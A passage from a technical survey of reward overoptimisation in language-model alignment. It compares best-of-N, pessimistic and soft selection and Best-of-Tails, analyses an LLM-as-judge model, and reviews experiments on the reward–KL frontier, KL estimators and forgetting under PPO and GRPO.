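Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with an open reward model as the proxy. As N increased, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's accuracy was essentially monotone. They also report several cases where the pessimistic method reached a higher peak accuracy than best-of-N.

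### Counting wins instead of reward

Block also coauthored a later paper defending best-of-N, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They point out that in the earlier experiments, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat the pessimistic method, either in performance or in the number of samples it needed. They attribute the gap between theory and practice to how the earlier paper measured success and error.

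They measure success by the win rate against the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. Their measure of error, ε_pw, is the average disagreement between the proxy and the true reward over pairs of responses from the reference model. A reversed ranking counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as ½. In the example, ε_pw is 0.00105. If the overrated response scored 20 instead of 1, ε² would rise from 0.001 to 0.4, but ε_pw and the output of best-of-N would not change.

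The excess mass, E_M, measures coverage. It is the total probability by which π* exceeds M times the reference model's probabilities. For the π* that gives a rare response 1% of the time, where the reference model gives that response with probability 0.00001, E_100 is 0.01 − 100 × 0.00001 = 0.009, and E_1000 is zero.

Because best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, the proxy and the true reward can disagree about its win rate by at most N·ε_pw. The full bound, up to a constant, is

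win-rate regret ≤ N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

For any method that only samples and scores responses, some rewards and some comparison policy make the regret at least of the order of the minimum of M·ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-N with a tuned N is therefore optimal in win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

The conclusion changes because rare, very valuable responses affect the win rate much less than they affect expected reward. Suppose that 1% of the comparison policy's responses are worth 50 and the rest are worth 1. A method that replaces the rare responses with ordinary ones, but otherwise matches the policy, loses 0.49 in expected reward but at most 0.01 in win rate. Huang and colleagues' lower bounds rely on such rare responses. When every response is either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and the two papers' conclusions are consistent.

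The earlier result still applies if the size of the reward matters, as it does when a rare failure is very harmful. Sriraman and Block suggest that the result is an artifact of its assumptions, but that seems too strong, since they also prove that a small ε_pw does not guarantee small regret in expected reward.

Best-of-N still overoptimises when N is too large, even in terms of win rate. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M by proxy score, rounded up. With N up to M this is ordinary best-of-N. With more samples it approaches the reference model conditioned on being in the top 1/M, and its regret is at most of the order of

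E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N.

With 1,000 samples and M = 25, the method picks at random from the top 40. In the example, about one of these is the overrated response, and the regret is about 0.02, compared with 0.506 for best-of-1,000. The table compares the methods in the example, each at its best setting. All but best-of-N have unlimited samples.

| Method | Best setting | Chance of the overrated response | Regret |
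|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy (KL penalty) | λ = 0.12 | 9.2% | 0.092 |
| Best-of-N | N = 77 | 7.4% | 0.074 |
| χ² penalty | β = 0.041 | 2.4% | 0.020 |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M = 19.6 | 2.0% | 0.016 |

Finding these settings requires knowing the true reward. Every method in the table nearly always returns the overrated response if its setting is aggressive enough. The ranking of the methods also depends on the scale of the proxy. If the overrated response scored 20, the χ² policy would return it a third of the time even at its best setting, while the last method's results would not change. Sriraman and Block prove that the χ² policy's win-rate regret can exceed that of the top-1/M policy by any factor.

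Their guarantees extend to win rates against another model, such as GPT-4 in some benchmarks. The bounds then grow by a factor of L, the largest ratio of that model's probability for any response to the reference model's probability for the same response. L could be enormous for long texts from a different model, and Sriraman and Block consider a uniform limit on such ratios unlikely to hold for good comparison policies because modern models write long responses.

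### Softened selection

Soft best-of-N chooses among N draws with probabilities proportional to exp(U/λ). With λ fixed, it approaches the tilted policy as N grows, so it also separates the amount of computation from the degree of trust in the proxy. In the example with λ = 0.12, a thousand samples give a regret of about 0.09.

A bound on the loss from proxy errors follows from the same argument as for best-of-N. With scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, nor more than exp(1/λ) times. The average error of its outputs is therefore at most

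ε · √min(N, exp(1/λ)).

The bound stops growing once N passes exp(1/λ), but it may already be far too large by then. At λ = 0.12, exp(1/λ) is about 4,000 and the bound on the error is about 2, which is useless for rewards that cannot exceed 1.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, compare soft best-of-N with the pessimistic method through a regret bound for any policy that multiplies reference probabilities by a weight w. Apart from terms that do not depend on w, the bound for scores between 0 and 1 is

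2 exp(−N·E[w]/max w) + ε·√E[w²]/E[w] − gain in proxy reward,

with averages over the reference model's responses. The first term is the error from having only N samples, and the second limits the harm from proxy errors. A weight that rises steeply with the score increases the gain but also makes the other two terms larger.

The balance between these terms depends on how many responses score near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues model the probability of scoring within u of the top score as u^(1/κ). They call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many responses score near the maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses "heavy-tailed" differently, for errors that make a few scores extremely high. When κ is small, high scores are rare, and the bound favours the exponential weights of soft best-of-N, which single them out. When κ is large, the bound favours the linear weights of the pessimistic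 method, because steeper weights add more distortion.

Their method, Best-of-Tails, moves between the two with weights

w = [1 + (q − 1)U/λ]^(1/(q−1)),

which are exponential as q approaches 1 and linear at q = 2. For each prompt it estimates κ from the sampled scores with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails. If the K best scores have gaps u₁, …, u_K from the maximum and the next score has gap u, the estimate is the average of log(u/uᵢ). The method then sets q = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts.

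For example, when K = 3 and κ₀ = 0.1, four best scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 give a κ of 1.40 and a q of 1.93, close to the linear rule. Scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 give a κ of 0.06 and a q of 1.37.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three reference models and four reward models. As N grew, the true reward of best-of-N and soft best-of-N tended to rise and then fall, while that of the pessimistic method tended to level off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the pessimistic method and avoided the decline. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of human preferences, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

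The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. It compares upper bounds on the regret, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller regret. Also, the proxy scores alone show how many responses score near the top, but not whether those scores are correct. The paper's linear rule is also milder than Huang and colleagues' rule, because even at its most aggressive it chooses responses in proportion to their scores, whereas the original can raise its cut-off and exclude low scorers. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the Hill estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can be inaccurate when the scores form several clusters.

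### A judge that can be solved exactly

The bounds above give orders of magnitude. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a regression model simple enough to yield formulas for the error. An input is a vector x of d numbers, and the correct answer is w_T·x/√d, where w_T is a hidden teacher vector. A student learns from n noisy examples by Bayesian linear regression, which gives it a normal distribution over possible answers to each new input, with mean m and standard deviation s. The student draws k answers from this distribution.

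A judge with its own vector w_R scores each answer y by −(y − w_R·x/√d)². The method then applies soft best-of-N to the k answers, with a selection temperature T in place of λ. Setting T = 0 gives best-of-k. The error is the squared distance between the chosen answer and the correct one.

For a single input, the only quantities that matter are m, s, the correct answer a, and the answer b that the judge scores highest. In an example with m = 0, s = 1, a = 1 and b = 2, b is above m, as it should be, but it overshoots a. This example and the large-k condition below do not come from the paper. Numerical integration gives the following errors for best-of-k.

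| Samples k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 32 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The first few samples move the chosen answer from the student's average towards the correct one. Beyond about six samples, selection moves it past the correct answer towards the judge's favourite, though drawing unlimited samples is still better than drawing one.

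For large k, the error of best-of-k is approximately

(b − a)² + (πs²/k²) · exp((b − m)²/s²) · [1 − 2(b − a)(b − m)/s²].

If the judge is perfect, b equals a and the error falls as 1/k², which Halder and Pehlevan prove. If the judge is imperfect and the square bracket is negative, the error approaches its limit from below, so some finite k is better than unlimited sampling. The bracket is −3 in the example. It would be positive if the judge's favourite were between 1 and about 1.37, and more samples would then still reduce the error at large k.

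At high temperatures, Halder and Pehlevan expand the error in powers of 1/t, where t = T/(2s²). The first terms are

(m − a)² + s² − (1 − 1/k)·C₁/t + (1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k)·C₂/t²,

with C₁ = 2(m − a)(m − b) + s² and C₂ = C₁ + (m − b)². C₁ is proportional to the covariance between the true squared error and the judge's penalty, so weak selection helps only if C₁ is positive. C₂ grows as the judge's favourite moves away from the student's average.

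If C₁ and C₂ are positive and t is below t* = 3C₂/C₁, the error is lowest at

k = 4t* / (3(t* − t)),

and above t* more samples always help. Suppose the student is right on average, with m = a = 0 and s = 1, but the judge prefers 3. Then t* is 30, and the best k is 2 at t = 10 and 4 at t = 20. The stakes are small at such weak selection. At t = 10, two samples reduce the error by only about 5%. With a perfect judge t* is at most 4.5, too low for the expansion to be reliable, so the formula gives no optimum within its range.

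For a fixed k there is also a best temperature, because a high temperature ignores the judge and a low one follows its mistakes. The high-temperature formula for the optimum is t = 2(1 − 2/k)·C₂/C₁. With unlimited samples the error has a simple exact form, with its minimum at t = 2(b − m)²/C₁ − 1, or at zero if that is negative. The high-temperature formula overstates t by 3 in this case, which matters little when t is large. In the example with the judge at 2, the exact optimum is T = 1.2, with an error of 0.44. The high-temperature formula gives T = 7.2, where the error is 1.10, worse than always taking the answer the judge scores highest.

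At a positive temperature, selection moves the average answer only part of the way to the one the judge scores highest, so a judge that exaggerates the correction can do better than a perfect judge. With unlimited samples and t = 1, the average moves exactly halfway. If it starts at 0 and the correct answer is 1, a judge that scores 2 highest moves the average to the correct answer.

In the model, with a perfect judge and plenty of training data, doubling the number of samples k cuts the error to a quarter, while doubling the amount of training data n hardly changes it. The advantage of drawing more samples shrinks as the noise in the task grows.

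Halder and Pehlevan tested the predictions on GSM8K with two open language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the answers and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored them, and they measured how often the selected answer was correct. With a simple judging prompt, the error had a minimum as k varied at a fixed temperature, and another as the temperature varied at a fixed k. A more detailed prompt, which made Mistral a stronger judge, lowered the best temperature but left the best k about the same, as the regression model predicts for a range of judges.

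They also tried a reward model trained to check each step of a mathematical solution. With this nearly ideal reward model and T = 0, the error fell nearly as a power of k, but not as 1/k². They attribute the different exponent to how thinly the model's answers are spread near the correct one. They describe the agreement as qualitative because GSM8K answers are either right or wrong and have no squared distance from the truth.

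## Reward and divergence measured in trained models

In May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how close best-of-N comes to the reward–KL frontier with real reward scores, and how close training comes. The simplified models leave both questions open. They estimated the frontier for two open language models and plotted best-of-N, PPO and GRPO against it.

### Two tasks and an estimated frontier

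The summarisation experiments used Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. The safety experiments used Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers. In each case, the reward model was built on a language model of the same family and size.

The researchers drew 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference model and estimated the frontier for penalties λ between 0.01 and 10. They ran best-of-N with N up to 10,000 and calculated its divergence with the estimator of Beirami and colleagues. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each response by how many standard deviations it scores above the group's average. The researchers trained 13 models with each algorithm on the safety task and 15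 with each on summarisation, varying the penalty, learning rate and other settings. The table gives the highest reward gain within the estimated frontier's range of divergence.

| Method | Safety, up to 9.14 nats | Share of the limit | Summarisation, up to 7.96 nats | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
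| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

The best PPO run on summarisation was too noisy to plot, so the paper's main plot shows another run, which gained 0.187. In the plots, best-of-N lies on or near the frontier at every divergence, while PPO and GRPO stay well below it. The shares in the table are only a rough measure of this gap, because some runs levelled off before the end of the range but the table compares them with the limit at the end. The gains are all in reward model scores, so the experiment shows how efficiently each method raises a proxy, not whether people would prefer the results.

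The ceiling is new, but earlier work had already reported the pattern. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N, and Yang and colleagues noted that best-of-N often beat more sophisticated methods in practice.

### Testing the estimator

The estimator puts sample averages into the covariance identity, which amounts to giving each of the n sampled responses a weight proportional to exp(r/λ). The estimated reward is the weighted average score, and the estimated divergence is

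KL = (weighted average score)/λ − log( average of exp(r/λ) ).

Suppose four responses score 0, 0, 1 and 2, and λ is 1. The weights are 0.083, 0.083, 0.224 and 0.610, so the estimated reward is 1.445, a gain of 0.695 over the plain average. The average of exp(r) is 3.027, so the estimated divergence is 1.445 − log 3.027 = 0.338 nats.

This is the exact frontier of a different model, which produces only the n sampled responses, each with probability 1/n. As λ falls, all the weight moves to the best sampled response and the divergence approaches its maximum of log n, which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 samples. The ranges in the experiment end near this value. The range for summarisation ends at 7.96 nats, where the weight is about as concentrated as if three or four responses shared it equally.

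A Gaussian reward with a standard deviation of 1, whose true frontier is √(2 KL), shows how far off the estimate can be. These calculations are not from the paper.

| Samples per prompt | Largest KL the estimate can reach | Average gain there | True largest gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

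The third column is also the average gain of best-of-N when N equals the number of samples. The estimated frontier and best-of-N therefore agree at large divergences partly because both end at the best of 10,000 draws. With a Gaussian reward, best-of-10,000 reaches this gain at 8.21 nats, one nat before the estimated frontier does, so it would appear slightly above the supposed limit. It actually achieves 95% of the possible gain at that divergence.

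Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that small samples underestimate the frontier and cut it short, as in the table. They conclude that about 1,000 samples are enough because the curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlap over most of the range, but both curves could be too low. With a Gaussian reward, the weights at a divergence of 3 nats are so uneven that 10,000 samples carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise in the estimate but not its downward bias.

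The estimate is much more reliable at one or two nats, so the agreement there is evidence that best-of-N is nearly optimal on these tasks. The estimated gain at a given divergence is, on average, never above the true gain, so the bias cannot explain the gap for PPO and GRPO. At large divergences, the trained models may be even further from the frontier than the plots show.

### Why trained policies fall short

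Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the gap to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Their runs suggest that tuning also matters, at least for PPO. On the safety task, the highest gain of a PPO run varied from 0.918 to 2.084 depending on the settings, while the highest gain of a GRPO run stayed between 1.886 and 2.117. The choice of algorithm matters too. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) found that DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, had 25% higher divergence than the paper's own method at the same reward on TL;DR.

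Part of the difficulty is that a training algorithm must estimate the divergence from a few sampled responses. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. For a token sampled from the current policy,

K1 = log(π/p),  K3 = p/π − 1 + log(π/p).

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence. In the two-response example where the good response has probability 3/4, K1 is 0.405 for the good response and −0.693 for the bad one, while K3 is 0.072 for the good response and 0.307 for the bad one. Weighted by the probability of each response, both average 0.131 nats.

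An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the model's weights changes both the estimate for each response and how often the model gives that response. The gradient includes only the change in frequency if developers subtract the estimate from the reward, and only the change in the estimate if they add it to the training loss. The table gives the gradient calculated for the two-response example, with respect to the log odds of the good response. A positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

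| Penalty | Gradient in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | 0.206 | – |
| K1 in the reward | 0.206 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.044 | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.250 | stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. In the example, K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model. K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, pulls in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, K1 in the reward gave better accuracy than K3 in the loss. The average relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions, and for Llama it was 16% and 4%. These figures do not measure how far either version is from the frontier. PPO also fell short, although it usually subtracts its penalty from the reward, so a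 biased gradient is at most part of the explanation.

GRPO would miss the tilted policy even with perfect optimisation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where the algorithm settles, ignoring its limit on the size of each update. For large groups, their result amounts to

π(y) = p(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

where β is the penalty coefficient and A(y) is the number of standard deviations by which y scores above the policy's own average. The exponential weight of the tilted policy is gone because K3 in the loss has the gradient of KL(p‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. With right-or-wrong rewards, a policy of this form still lies exactly on the frontier for each prompt. In the three-outcome example, it achieves about 99% of the possible gain at both 0.11 and 0.76 nats, so the change of formula costs little there.

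Dividing by the standard deviation also tends to make GRPO spread its divergence evenly over prompts, as best-of-N does. In the earlier example of two prompts with standard deviations of 1 and 3, tilting by the normalised reward raises the average reward by 3.83, while the optimum at the same average divergence is 4.28. But best-of-N also spreads its divergence evenly and came close to the frontier in the experiments, so the even spread is unlikely to explain most of GRPO's shortfall on those tasks.

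Best-of-N treats every prompt separately, whereas a trained model has one set of weights for all of them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) shows that maximising the penalised objective over any set of allowed policies is the same as finding the allowed policy with the smallest divergence from the tilted policy. For a neural network, the allowed policies are those its weights can represent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the same result to find the best policy under an added constraint.

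Suppose the reward favours one of two responses on half of the prompts and is indifferent on the rest, and the network cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Raising the probability of the favoured response from 1/2 to 3/4 then produces a divergence of 0.131 nats on every prompt. A network that could distinguish them would get the same average reward with half the average divergence. Real networks can distinguish most prompts, but a change learned on one prompt often carries over to others, and the estimated frontier does not account for this.

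Noise in the divergence estimate can also affect training. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) tested a lower-variance estimator while training a model to write text with a chosen sentiment, and found that runs with this estimator consistently reached high rewards at reasonable divergences. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes two further sources of error. Training uses only a finite number of prompts and responses, and implementations often clip extreme log ratios, which changes the penalty.

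A weak penalty also seems to let the model drift in ways that earn no reward. Two of the GRPO runs on summarisation differed only in the penalty coefficient, and within the same range of divergence the gain was 0.273 with a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.175 with 0.00001. The experiments cover only two fairly small models and do not separate the effects of noise, shared weights and tuning. The more recent training studies compare algorithms with one another and not with an estimated ceiling, so it is unclear whether larger models show the same gap.

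### Does divergence predict lost abilities?

A KL budget makes sense only if divergence measures something worth preserving. The best-known evidence that it does is in *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, or by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Among models that performed similarly on the new task, those trained with GRPO had lost much less of their earlier ability.

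A trained model's divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much it forgot. A quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment where the researchers could train to convergence. In that experiment, a network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit. The researchers calculated which set of correct labels required the least divergence and trained the network on them by supervised learning. It forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm.

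Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO moves the model less than imitating outside answers does, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it moves the model more than the best possible policy would. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute their result to the source of the training data. GRPO samples from the model itself and so reinforces responses the model already gives, whereas supervised answers can come from a quite different distribution. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's correct responses behaved like GRPO.

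The best predictor of forgetting was KL(p‖π), rather than the KL budget's divergence, KL(π‖p). KL(p‖π) gives heavy weight to lost responses, so it comes close to measuring forgetting itself. In the image experiment, KL(π‖p) did almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

Other studies have found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in lost performance. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation was based on only six trained models. *Evolutionary Strategies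 lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy on an old task fell as divergence grew under evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights. It found no such relationship under GRPO, but GRPO's penalty kept the divergence from growing steadily, and any relationship is hard to detect over a narrow range of divergences.

The results are mixed partly because most of these studies measure divergence on the new task and forgetting on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that divergence on an old task's data bounds the loss of reward on that task. According to the paper, divergence on the new task provides such a bound only if the two sets of data are similar enough. The sub-Gaussian ceiling has the same limitation, since it applies to one prompt at a time. A model could match the reference model exactly on every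 mathematics prompt and still have forgotten how to write French. The output distribution also does not show how the model computes its answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two training methods inside a 3-billion-parameter model and finds that reinforcement learning preserves more of the original circuits, the groups of attention heads behind particular abilities. It suggests that this may explain some of the difference in forgetting that output divergence does not.

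Experiments that change the penalty give stronger evidence than correlations. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A small penalty substantially reduced forgetting, and the models learned the new task at least as well as without it. Combining the penalty with some training on data like that of earlier stages reduced forgetting by a factor of more than seven without slowing learning. The penalty therefore protects abilities in practice, even if the size of the divergence is an imperfect guide to how much a model has lost.

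Divergence in trained models can be large. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as later fine-tuning moved models away from their starting point. Most of the paper's training runs stayed below 0.3 nats per token, but that limit allows up to 60 nats over a 200-token response, far above the range that the frontier experiments measured.

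### Equal divergence, different behaviour

Two policies with the same reward and divergence can still differ in ways that readers notice. Yang and colleagues' lemma rules this out only near the frontier, and trained models are not near it. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that the estimated divergence did not reflect. They also warn that a model trained against an estimate of its own divergence may learn to exploit the estimate's errors. Best-of-N avoids this because it doesn't use an estimate.

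Reward and divergence together can be more informative than reward alone. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* compared models by the reward model's scores and by GPT-4's preferences. The two rankings were highly correlated, but the reward-based win rates agreed with GPT-4's only after the researchers adjusted them for divergence. This is probably because some of the reward gained at a large divergence comes from error in the reward model. Divergence then helps show when the reward is unreliable, which is a different use from measuring lost abilities.

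### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training models to reason at length, leaves it out on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model with a check of the final answer, which removes one of the original reasons to stay close. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral AI's reasoning models, reports that under GRPO the policy "diverges substantially regardless" of the penalty and that keeping a copy of the reference model requires too much computation. DAPO remains in use, for example as the default algorithm in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026).

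Removing the divergence penalty often has little effect on accuracy. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it raised GRPO's average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0% and lowered that of the paper's own variant from 54.1% to 53.3%. *APO* (2025) found clearer harm in models that handle both images and text. Without the penalty, these models learned to reason faster, but their reasoning later declined, and they did worse on general benchmarks throughout. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty can also keep training stable when the responses come from an outdated version of the model, as they do in many large training runs.

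The frontier still limits models trained this way, but we can no longer use λ to predict where training will end. For right-or-wrong rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues give another way to predict the endpoint. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning without a penalty converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence from the reference model. That policy is the reference model conditioned on being correct, if the allowed policies include it.

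That result helps judge how much divergence a reasoning model needs. A problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time needs only the 4.6 nats calculated earlier. If training moved the model 50 nats on that problem, about 45 of them would be unnecessary for correctness. The proof assumes that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, which is not true of neural networks in general, and real training stops early. A large divergence in practice shows that these models move far from their starting point, but it is weak support for *DAPO*'s argument because they may not need to move that far.
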